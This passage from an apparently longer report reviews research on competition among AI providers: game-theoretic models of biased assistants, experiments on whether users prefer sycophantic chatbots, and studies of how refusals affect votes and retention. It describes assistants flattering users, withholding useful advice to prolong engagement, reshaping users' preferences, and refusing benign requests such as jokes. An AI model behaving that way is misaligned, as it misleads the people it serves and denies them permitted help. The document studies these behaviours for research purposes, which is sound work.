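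The researchers also compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of individual Americans. The best mixture of models again came closer to people's answers than any single model did. But these tests measure average error, while the theorems require a small error for every action and state. And in the first two tests, the providers were all one model given different instructions, so they lacked the commercial goals that make real providers' biases worrying.

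Collina and colleagues then simulated the game with up to six artificial providers. The user necessarily got at least what the theorem guarantees, and she usually got more. In most cases, adding just a second provider helped her considerably.

### Many users and personalized models

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to providers that, like real ones, serve many people who want different things. Each user now picks one provider. Because providers may know different things, the benchmark for each user is what a perfectly aligned provider could do for her with the information all providers share.

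The result depends on whether a model can treat users differently. A personalized assistant can, because it has a record of past conversations or a profile of the user, but an anonymous model, such as one anybody can download, behaves the same way toward everyone.

The condition, Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. First, each provider's utility must be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action:

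*U*<sub>j</sub> ≈ λ<sub>j1</sub>*F*<sub>j1</sub> + … + λ<sub>jn</sub>*F*<sub>jn</sub> + constant,

where *F*<sub>ji</sub> is how much provider *j* likes what user *i* does, and λ<sub>ji</sub> is how much weight it puts on that user. Second, each user's utility must be close to a non-negative combination of the *F*<sub>ji</sub> that concern her. With personalized models, every user then gets close to her benchmark in every equilibrium. If all providers served one user badly, one of them could gain by offering her a better model without changing anything for the others.

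The same condition can leave everyone uninformed when the models are anonymous. Suppose 20 candidates are running for a local office, and only one would do the job well. Two voters, Ann and Ben, don't know which one. For each of them, voting for the right candidate is worth 1, staying home is worth 0.1 and a wrong vote is worth nothing. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, less than staying home, so they don't vote without advice.

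Suppose two providers know which candidate is right for two voters, Ann and Ben. The first provider gets 1/3 if Ann votes for that candidate and 2/3 if Ben stays home. The second gets 1/3 if Ben votes for the candidate and 2/3 if Ann stays home. An anonymous model can't inform one voter without informing the other, so if either provider reveals the candidate, both voters vote for that candidate and each provider gets 1/3. If both providers keep quiet, both voters stay home and each provider gets 2/3. Keeping quiet is therefore an equilibrium, and in it each voter gets 0.1 instead of the 1 they would get if informed.

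With personalized models, the first provider can gain 1/3 by informing only Ann, and the second can do the same with Ben. Both voters end up informed, and each provider gets 1/3. That is less than if both had kept quiet, but neither can prevent it alone. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic result on pricing, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete their profits away.

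With anonymous models, every user gets close to her benchmark if each provider's utility is itself a non-negative combination of the users' utilities and providers can reveal everything they know. This stronger condition on utilities is nearly the same as assuming that providers wish their users well and differ only in whom they favor. Adding one user with different goals can also break the guarantee for existing users, which does not happen with personalized models.

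Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The error was about 30 to 40 percent larger under the stronger condition than under the weaker one. Under the weaker condition, some groups were harder to match than others, and very conservative respondents were the hardest political group to match. The language models weren't competing for users, so the test measures only whether their opinions are diverse enough.

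Personalization can also harm users. The paper notes that a single adviser who can speak to each person privately can tailor what it reveals to exploit each of them. The user's protection is a rival's better offer, which works only if she recognizes it as better.

### When every provider wants the same thing

Market alignment requires biases that offset each other. Suppose two providers have utilities *u* + *b* and *u* − *b*. With equal weights, they average to *u*, so the condition holds exactly. Now suppose both also value engagement, *e*, which is higher when the user keeps chatting. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the average becomes

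*u* + (2*w* − 1)*b* + *e*.

Changing the weights changes how much of *b* remains, but *e* stays. The constant can't remove *e*, because *e* varies across actions. *b* can cancel *e* only if *b* is a multiple of *e* and is large enough.

An invented example shows what this can cost the user. A traveler asks two assistants which of two hotels to book and whether to spend another hour planning the trip. Each hotel is equally likely to suit him better, and the extra hour is useful 60 percent of the time. The assistants know the answers, and the values on a scale of 100 are:

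- The right hotel is worth 30 points to him and the wrong one 10.
- The right decision about the extra hour is worth 30 points and the wrong one 10.
- The first provider gains 15 points if he books the first hotel and loses 15 if he books the second, and the other provider has the opposite bias.
- Both providers gain 25 points if he stays for the hour.

Without the last item, market alignment holds exactly, and he gets the full 60 points in every equilibrium. With it, there is an equilibrium in which both assistants recommend the right hotel but never mention whether the hour is worthwhile. He stays, because an hour that is probably useful is worth 22 points on average and stopping is worth 18, and he gets 52 points in total. Neither provider gains by telling him whether the hour is worthwhile because, leaving the hotel aside, it gets 35 points even from a useless hour and 30 if he stops.

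No choice of weights gets the error below 12.5 points, so the theorem guarantees him only 60 − 25 = 35, less than the 42 he would average with no advice. Weak Market Alignment also fails, because *e* is part of what each provider wants from each user, so personalized models wouldn't help.

In another equilibrium, both assistants tell him when to stop. Neither provider gains by having its assistant alone keep quiet, because he would still hear it from the other. Each provider would still prefer the silent equilibrium by 2 points. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) observes that broad claims about equilibria are delicate when several advisers compete to persuade someone. Here, the shared bias removes the guarantee that every equilibrium is good for the user, but it doesn't make harm certain.

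AI providers plausibly share a bias toward flattering users. Most gain when users return or renew their subscriptions, and many learn from users' ratings. If users like flattery, all these providers have a reason to supply it, even if they differ in politics or in the products they promote.

One provider without the shared bias would restore the guarantee. If a third company's utility is *u*, all the weight can go to that company, and the others' interest in engagement no longer matters. A company that charges a flat monthly fee might even prefer shorter conversations, because it pays for computing power. A provider that declines to cultivate influence is therefore very valuable to users in this model. But the model takes the set of providers as given and leaves out their revenue, so it can't be used to predict whether such a provider would survive.

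### What users have to know and do

Even when the assistants' biases are diverse, the user has to use the competition well. In the main version of the game, she questions every assistant and combines their answers correctly. Few people will do that for an ordinary question, though a hospital or a bank might for an important one.

A user who picks a single assistant has to know beforehand how well she would do with each. That is a reasonable expectation for code, which she can test, but harder to meet for advice whose quality she can't judge even afterward. The traveler would have to find out how often each assistant failed to tell him to stop planning, and a pleasant conversation might convince him that it hadn't failed. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their first model is highly stylized. It assumes that the user draws correct conclusions from what she hears, and that providers reach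 an equilibrium that can be hard to compute even in simpler games.

The user also has to know what she wants. The traveler knows roughly how much a wasted hour matters to him, but someone who asks whether to leave a marriage may not have a settled view of what a good result would be, and may form one during the conversation.

Providers also have to keep the models that users evaluated. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that training is expensive and a deployed model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. But providers often replace their models or retrain them on feedback. An assistant that was frank during a company's trial period may be more flattering a year later. The researchers suggest that game theory without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents remember more and change over time.

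### When the model changes what the user wants

Both papers treat the user's utility as fixed. Suppose instead that the assistants gradually make the traveler enjoy planning for its own sake, until an hour of it is worth 25 points more to him. His new utility is *u* + *e*, which equals the average of the two providers' utilities. Market alignment then holds without error, so the theorem guarantees that he gets what he now wants in every equilibrium.

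He therefore stays for the extra hour every time, even when an assistant tells him that it won't improve the trip. He still scores 52 points by his original goals, the same as when the assistants kept quiet. But he no longer has any complaint, so a satisfaction survey would show an improvement.

Competition does nothing to prevent this, because both providers gain from the change. Their biases cancel out only while the user's goals stay independent of the providers' goals. Some changes in what people want are welcome, as when a good teacher gives a pupil a taste for mathematics. Distinguishing welcome changes from unwelcome ones requires a standard other than the user's current preferences, such as what he wanted before or what he would endorse if he knew how the change came about, and neither paper provides one.

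### Platforms that learn from their users

Competition can also fail users when providers have no harmful goals. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that want only to attract as many users as possible. Each platform chooses an algorithm that recommends options and learns from how well they turn out. Each user then picks a platform and stays with it.

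With a single user, competition gets her the best algorithm, because a platform with a worse one loses her to a rival that offers it. With many users, a platform's quality also depends on how much data the other users provide. Let *R*<sub>A</sub>(*n*) be what a user gets from algorithm *A* when *n* people use it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if platforms keep their data separate, a market of *N* users can settle at any level of quality between the best possible *R*<sub>A</sub>(1) and the best possible *R*<sub>A</sub>(*N*).

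Suppose the best algorithm is worth 70 points to a lone user and 95 to each user when everybody uses it, while a mediocre one is worth 60 and 80. If everyone is already on the platform with the mediocre algorithm, anyone who left alone for the better one would go from 80 points to 70, so nobody moves, even though they would all be better off moving together. The leading platform could let its value to each user fall to 70 before it lost anyone. A platform that entered early has this advantage. In the entry model that Jagadeesan and Jordan later developed with Steinhardt, a newcomer can overcome such an advantage in data, but only because it faces a weaker safety constraint.

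Sharing the data doesn't fully solve the problem. Platforms learn by sometimes recommending options that may turn out badly, and each user would rather have other people try them. If a platform experimented as much as would be best for everyone, it would lose users to a more cautious rival that learned from the same data. In one version of the model, sharing leads to a single level of quality when both platforms choose the same algorithm. That level lies strictly between the best and worst outcomes with separate data, so sharing helps users if the market would otherwise settle near the worst outcome and hurts them if it would settle near the best.

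The range is narrower when users care mostly about immediate results, and probably also for AI models that learn mostly from other sources. However, the model is too favorable to AI providers in one respect, because it assumes that platforms learn from how much each recommendation really benefited the user, not from ratings or return visits. Jagadeesan and colleagues add that platforms with other sources of revenue, such as advertising, may push the market toward the lower end of the range.

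## Whether users prefer sycophantic assistants

Rival providers share a reason to flatter users only if users like flattery. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether they do in experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Most found that people rate a sycophantic assistant higher or choose it over the alternative, but one found that people liked a more sycophantic assistant slightly less. These results are easier to reconcile given that the alternatives ranged from an ordinary chatbot to one instructed to condemn whatever the user had done.

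### Approval or disapproval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) first measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done or plan to do. The study used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people who other readers thought had behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

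Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, though this figure appears to be in percentage points and to average the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). The 51 comes from the Reddit posts, where the human approval rate was zero by design, so it cannot be a percentage increase. The rate also leaves out answers that took no clear stand. On the requests for advice, the typical model took a clear stand in only 885 cases.

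The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, for instance over household chores, and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or said they were in the wrong. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Approval raised every rating:

| What participants rated | Scenarios with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Scenarios with a supposed human or AI author (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
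|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Participants rated quality and their likelihood of returning from 1 to 7, and trust from 0 to 7. In the live chat, the likelihood of returning increased by 13 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.88 points. A warm, informal tone made no reliable difference to perceived quality or the wish to return, so friendliness doesn't seem to substitute for agreement.

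After the live chat, people who had used the approving chatbot also felt 25 percent more in the right about their conflicts than those who had used the disapproving one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. A provider that trained on these ratings would strengthen the behavior that left people less inclined to make up.

But the live chat compared the approving chatbot with a harsh one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the earlier version of the study, gives the chatbots' hidden instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the live chat compared something close to existing products with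 an assistant that was supposed to find fault. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that participants often mistook neutral answers for approval. People who don't want to return to an assistant that condemns them may still be happy with a fair one.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in political conversations. The 3,285 participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. They consistently preferred and chose chatbots that validated their beliefs over ones that challenged them, and they saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

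That misperception is a serious problem for a provider that wants to compete on frankness. Users who mistake agreement for neutrality believe they already have an impartial adviser, so they have no reason to look for another. If they do try a franker assistant, they may think it is biased.

One of the experiments by Rathje and colleagues tested chatbots that supplied facts separately from chatbots that only validated or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, in PsyPost). One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A provider might therefore keep much of the appeal of sycophancy, and do less to make users' views more extreme, with an assistant that acknowledges why somebody holds a view and still presents the evidence against it. Nobody has tested how well such an assistant would do against a fully sycophantic one.

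### A choice among three styles

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave people a wider choice. In one of their five studies, 500 Americans described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each then had a short conversation with three unlabeled chatbots:

- a sycophantic one, which agreed with the user and supported his views;
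- a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides;
- a challenging one, which questioned his reasoning and offered counterarguments.

When asked which of the three chatbots they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 percent of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. With 500 participants, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so this is only just a majority. The study's reported test statistic (χ² = 103.35) is possible only if the other 227 people split 125 to 102, which means one of the remaining styles got 25.0 percent and the other 20.4 percent. The statistic doesn't show which style got the larger share.

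People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

A majority preference also doesn't mean that every provider should flatter. If four providers offered the sycophantic style and shared its supporters equally, each would get less than 14 percent of users. A fifth provider could attract more users than that with either of the less popular styles, if people tried all of them before choosing.

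Customers may not know in advance that they will like validation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support from an AI system or from somebody close to them. The participants wanted far more emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and recognition (by 0.64) from people than from AI. But when 391 other people discussed a situation with a chatbot, they rated the sycophantic version well above the neutral one for these two kinds of support, while their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. A provider that relied on surveys of what people want from AI would therefore underestimate how much they enjoy validation.

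The preference also lasted longer than one conversation. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, participants had 12 conversations with a chatbot that kept the same style throughout, except for a control group that had none. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

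The study's dropout rate is a rough measure of whether people abandon an assistant that doesn't flatter them. About 16 percent of participants with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly among the three styles. But participants were paid for their time and could earn a $10 bonus for completing every session, so many would probably have stayed with an assistant they didn't much like.

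This comparison still overstates how much appeal an existing product would lose by becoming less sycophantic. Because language models tend toward sycophancy, the researchers had a second model remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers. The neutral version was therefore probably less warm than an ordinary assistant, which was not among the choices. The three-week study also used topics that made flattery especially tempting, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

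### More flattery than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked instead whether people would like an ordinary assistant better if it flattered them more. Their 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 tasks common in economic research, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus encouragement to make participants feel confident in their initial leaning.

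Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the share was 77 percent. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or on the newer GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare the effect of flattery with that of a better model:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
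|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The negative effects of sycophancy are tiny, and the one on reuse is only weakly significant (*p* < 0.10), with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 0.1. The experiment gives little reason to think that people dislike extra flattery, but it nearly rules out any sizable average demand for it in these tasks. Performance mattered more, since moving to the newer model raised people's wish to use the assistant again more than three times as much as extra sycophancy lowered it.

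Participants had some reason for their mild preference. Among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the ordinary chatbot made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Users of the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, choices moved together by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An ordinary assistant can therefore be somewhat sycophantic and still raise points people had overlooked, but extra flattery seems to reduce this benefit.

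### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in at least four ways that might explain the disagreement: the subject of the conversation, the alternative to the sycophantic assistant, whether choices had consequences, and how long people used the assistant.

| Experiment | Subject | Alternative to the sycophantic version | Measure of preference | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Disapproving | Ratings, stated wish to return | One session |
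| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Challenging | Ratings, choice of chatbot | Brief conversations |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | Personal situations | Neutral or challenging | Stated choice | One session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longer study | Personal dilemmas | Neutral or challenging | Ratings | Three weeks |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Ordinary | Ratings, choice with a small chance of taking effect | One session |

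The results probably differ mainly because the assistants were compared with different alternatives. From harshest to most flattering, the chatbots were disapproving, challenging, neutral, ordinary and extra-sycophantic. People's ratings rise from the disapproving version to roughly the ordinary assistant, then fall slightly. Both results are what one would expect if most people like a moderate amount of validation.

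The sizes of the effects also fit this account, under which a large change in behavior on one side of the preferred level should affect ratings more than a moderate change close to it. In the live chat about personal conflicts, replacing disapproval with approval raised perceived quality by about 8 percent of the scale's range. In the economic tasks, extra sycophancy lowered perceived usefulness by less than 2 percent of the range. This comparison is only approximate because one study measured sycophancy by how often a model approved of users' actions and the other by how one-sided its arguments were.

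The preference for sycophancy may also depend on the subject. In many of the economic tasks, a bad answer could cost the participant money, such as a $3 bonus for correctly estimating a probability. In a personal dispute, such as a quarrel with a sister, there is no bonus to lose, and it is pleasant to hear that the other person started it. Rathje and colleagues also found a preference for sycophancy in politics, where people's views are often part of how they see themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves expect that flattery could have stronger effects on decisions that involve a person's identity or self-image.

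The study's own data allow only a limited test. Participants were more likely to want an AI conversation about tasks with a correct answer and less likely to want one about moral tasks, which suggests they were looking for help more than comfort. But the main ratings combine all 30 tasks, so they don't show whether extra flattery was more welcome in the moral ones. The clearest test would offer people with a personal conflict a choice between an ordinary assistant and a more sycophantic one.

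Whether participants' choices had real consequences explains less of the disagreement between the two studies than one might expect. Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that their choice of chatbot might determine which one they would use later, whereas Cheng and colleagues only asked about intentions. If this difference explained the disagreement, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants should have praised the more sycophantic chatbot but avoided it when the choice counted. Instead, they also rated it as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The incentive was weak in any case, because the choice took effect for only 1 percent of participants and applied to a chat of a few minutes.

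Participants in both studies finished in a single sitting, so duration can't explain why the two disagree. But duration matters a great deal to a provider that depends on renewals.

### How the appeal changes over weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a related trait, acting like a friend, over four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of a Meta model to make this trait stronger or weaker. At its strongest, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At its weakest, the model was cold and formal. Acting like a friend differs from sycophancy, since a friend can disagree, but both can make an assistant more appealing without making it more useful.

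Each of the 2,028 British participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points, as people gradually came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. They found the two about equally helpful throughout the month.

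Providers that learn from reactions to short conversations can thus overestimate how much users will like a warm assistant later, as Kirk and colleagues conclude. A provider that waited a month before comparing two versions would see much less reason to choose the warmer one.

People with the friendly versions, however, reported more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment. The difference averaged about 6 points and grew over the four weeks. These users also became more interested in future AI companionship. If people keep coming back to something they enjoy less, return visits are an even worse guide than ratings to what helps users, and a provider that trains on return visits may preserve behavior that ratings would no longer support.

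The two long studies had opposite results on whether people keep feeling understood. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, this feeling grew over time, and faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. In the four-week study, it declined for everyone, and faster with the friendly versions. Agreement may stay pleasant for longer than jokes and declarations of feeling, which could explain the difference. But the studies also differed in their topics, questions and number of sessions, so this explanation is a guess.

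### Whether models already flatter as much as users want

If extra flattery wins no customers, companies may have little competitive reason to make assistants more sycophantic than they are now. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a trend toward more sycophancy by sending 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. Another language model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

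All 54 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65 percent were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering version. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the increase has been small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.136). Even if this increase continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering chatbot.

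The comparison offers only limited reassurance. It covers only first replies to economic questions, and *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites research showing that an interaction's context can make models considerably more sycophantic. The rater identified no arguments on either side for about a quarter of the combinations of model, task and leaning, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced. The researchers also gave most models the experiment's instructions instead of the ones providers use in consumer products, although they did include replies taken directly from ChatGPT.

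Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point," the level of validation they like best. Their results are consistent with this, but also with a preference for much less flattery. Suppose a user's satisfaction falls with the square of the distance between the share of supporting arguments he gets and the share he prefers. If he likes 62 percent better than 77 percent, his preferred share must be below the midpoint, which is about 70 percent. It could be 65 percent or 50 percent. Settling this would require testing a version less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, which the experiment didn't do.

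An average can also hide large differences between users. If half of them preferred 50 percent supporting arguments and the other half 75 percent, average satisfaction would be highest at 62.5 percent, which nobody preferred. Providers could then gain by offering different styles to different people. Judging by the experiment with three styles, many people would choose validation, but a sizable minority would not.

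Kirk and colleagues have better evidence of a preferred level for friendliness, because they tested five levels of it. People found moderately friendly versions the most appealing and liked the friendliest one less. The median model released in 2025 was also moderately friendly by the same measure. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, friendliness rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Providers may thus have moved toward what users like, whether or not they intended to. If friendliness kept rising at that rate, their models would eventually become less popular.

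Both findings suggest that the market doesn't push flattery or friendliness up without limit. They don't show that it settles at a harmless level, because the amount of validation people enjoy may still mislead them. The approving chatbot in the live-chat experiment was about as sycophantic as commercial models, and it made people less willing to repair their relationships than the disapproving one did. In the economic experiment, the ordinary chatbot improved decisions compared with a group that decided without AI. The live-chat experiment had no comparable group that went without advice, so it remains unclear whether ordinary assistants leave people in personal conflicts worse off than having no assistant.

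### When users notice

Flattery should be less profitable if customers recognize it. To learn how users recognize it, Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the constant praise more irritating than harmful. One complained that the assistant complimented even a routine programming question before answering it.

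Extravagant praise was the easiest sign to spot, but users also devised tests:

- They submitted work or ideas whose quality they already knew. One person building a startup proposed plans with obvious weaknesses, and ChatGPT endorsed them anyway.
- They asked the same question in different ways and noticed that the answer changed to suit the wording.
- They pretended to be somebody else.
- They gave the same request to a rival such as Claude or Gemini, or to an earlier version of ChatGPT.

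These tests make flattery less of a credence attribute. A founder whose business plan was praised can submit a bad plan and see whether the assistant praises that too. Someone in a dispute with a roommate can describe it from the roommate's side. If the assistant agrees with both of them, its agreement is little evidence that either is right. Such checks take a few minutes, so people could use them to choose between providers.

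Most people probably don't notice when an assistant is sycophantic. The researchers collected their material by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so it overrepresents people who had noticed it. Few participants in experiments seem to have done so. Cheng and colleagues report that people often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the earlier version of their study, these participants mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had used the disapproving chatbot.

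General awareness of the problem may not help much either. In the economic experiment, some people named sycophancy or flattery as a major concern about AI, but an ordinary AI conversation affected their choices much as it affected everyone else's. In the experiment on personal disputes, telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't weaken its influence on their judgment.

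Noticing flattery doesn't necessarily lead people to switch providers. Many of the Reddit users instead told ChatGPT to adopt a more critical persona or reworded their requests. These users remain customers, so the provider loses little by leaving the default as it is, though the Reddit study doesn't show how many people left because of flattery. Widespread complaints can still have an effect, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

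Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately sought affirmation from assistants, and the researchers argue against eliminating it altogether. This group is difficult for providers to serve because other users in the same discussions warned that lonely people and those with mental health problems were the most likely to become dependent on that affirmation. A franker default might protect these users, but they would also have more reason than most to leave.

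### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments followed people who paid for one of several real, competing products and decided each month whether to keep it. A limited search of 2026 preprints for work on sycophancy and willingness to pay, choice or retention found no such study. The closest substitutes are which chatbot participants chose for another short conversation and the dropout rates among paid participants.

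Outside the experiments, people also choose an assistant for its price, its performance at work and what it remembers about them, which could change the result. A customer who enjoys flattery might still stay with a blunter assistant that writes better code, and one who dislikes it might stay with a flattering assistant to keep years of saved conversations. The experiments deliberately excluded these factors, which makes the effect of flattery easier to identify but its effect on sales harder to predict.

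Even a small effect could matter commercially. If 95 percent of subscribers renewed each month, 54 percent would remain after a year. If a change in the assistant's manner lowered monthly renewal to 93.5 percent, only 45 percent would remain. A provider can learn little from a 1.5-point difference in an experiment on short chats about whether it faces a similar loss or a gain.

Measuring such effects takes far more people than academic studies usually have. If 70 percent of subscribers normally renew after six months, a provider would need about 33,000 subscribers for each version of its assistant to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in that rate. Each group would be small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but more than 20 times the size of the whole economic experiment.

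A provider considering making its assistant less sycophantic would learn most from comparing its current assistant with a slightly franker one. Existing studies mostly test larger changes, or changes toward more sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues included an unmodified chatbot in two of their experiments, but they emphasize users' preference for the sycophantic version over the challenging one. Someone could easily accept a little less praise and still refuse to use an assistant that argues with everything he says.

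It is also unclear whether people would change their minds if they knew more about the effects of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues propose in-product notices and education about sycophancy, and Ibrahim and colleagues call for testing warnings about later consequences. In the choice study, participants tried all three styles but didn't learn that three weeks of validation could leave them slightly less satisfied with the people around them. A provider could offer that information with a franker assistant and see whether customers who received the information were more willing to stay.

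## Whether users reward refusals and public safety stands

Users often fail to notice flattery, so their preference for it is weak evidence of how they respond to safety choices they can see, such as refusals and public stands that make the news. Most studies find that refusals put users off. But when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, its Claude app rose to the top of the download charts.

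### How refusals affect votes and conversations

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons and separated refusals by the reason the model gave. Ethical refusals were based on safety, law or morality, and technical refusals on a limitation, such as having no access to the current gold price. Some models voiced an ethical concern but still helped, for example by warning against gambling before supplying a betting formula.

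| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical warning, then help | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals beat an ordinary answer only 4 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for technical refusals and 27 percent for warnings followed by help. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment on the user, although the votes don't show why people chose as they did. Only the people who made the requests vote, so the results leave out the views of other people whom an answer might harm.

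Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points, after accounting for which models were competing and how the other one responded. Because ethical refusals make up only 2.7 percent of answers, they lower a typical model's overall win rate by only about one point. About 70 percent of them concerned prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful, such as jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A provider could therefore recover most of that point without answering any flagged request, though the tool surely misses some dangerous requests.

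Voters were a little more forgiving of ethical refusals when the tool flagged the prompt, though these refusals still lost far more often than they won. They won 11 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for other prompts, and 15 percent when the request involved illegal activity.

Users who vote against a refusal may still keep using the model. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people do after a refusal, using logs of real conversations with 15 models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. For example, Vicuna, an open model, received the same request for a violent gangster's speech in two conversations. The user it refused left, and the user it helped sent another message. Kireyev compared many near-identical prompts and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences in content and risk.

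Users of a model called Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. Once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, the difference shrank to 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The adjustment matters because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the answer.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a pool of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, 13.4 for the November 2023 version, 9.8 for the January 2024 version, and practically zero for the later GPT-4.1 mini. Newer models may refuse more gracefully, but they also had different users, which could explain the smaller drops. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and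 2.9 in a sample with a higher share of risky conversations.

More messages aren't always a good sign. In one pool, GPT-3.5's users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, but 78 percent of their non-empty replies repeated or escalated the request. A provider that retrained its model to prolong conversations would count those replies as a success.

Kireyev measured only whether users sent one more message, not whether they canceled a subscription or switched providers. The conversations came from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a commercial product.

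### The wording of a refusal

Providers can soften the penalty by refusing in a different way. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to play users with innocent or malicious motives. A participant might request classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to turn them into something offensive. The assistant then did one of five things:

- refused without giving a reason;
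- refused and explained why;
- declined but offered related information;
- gave general information without any details that someone could act on, which the researchers call partial compliance;
- answered in full.

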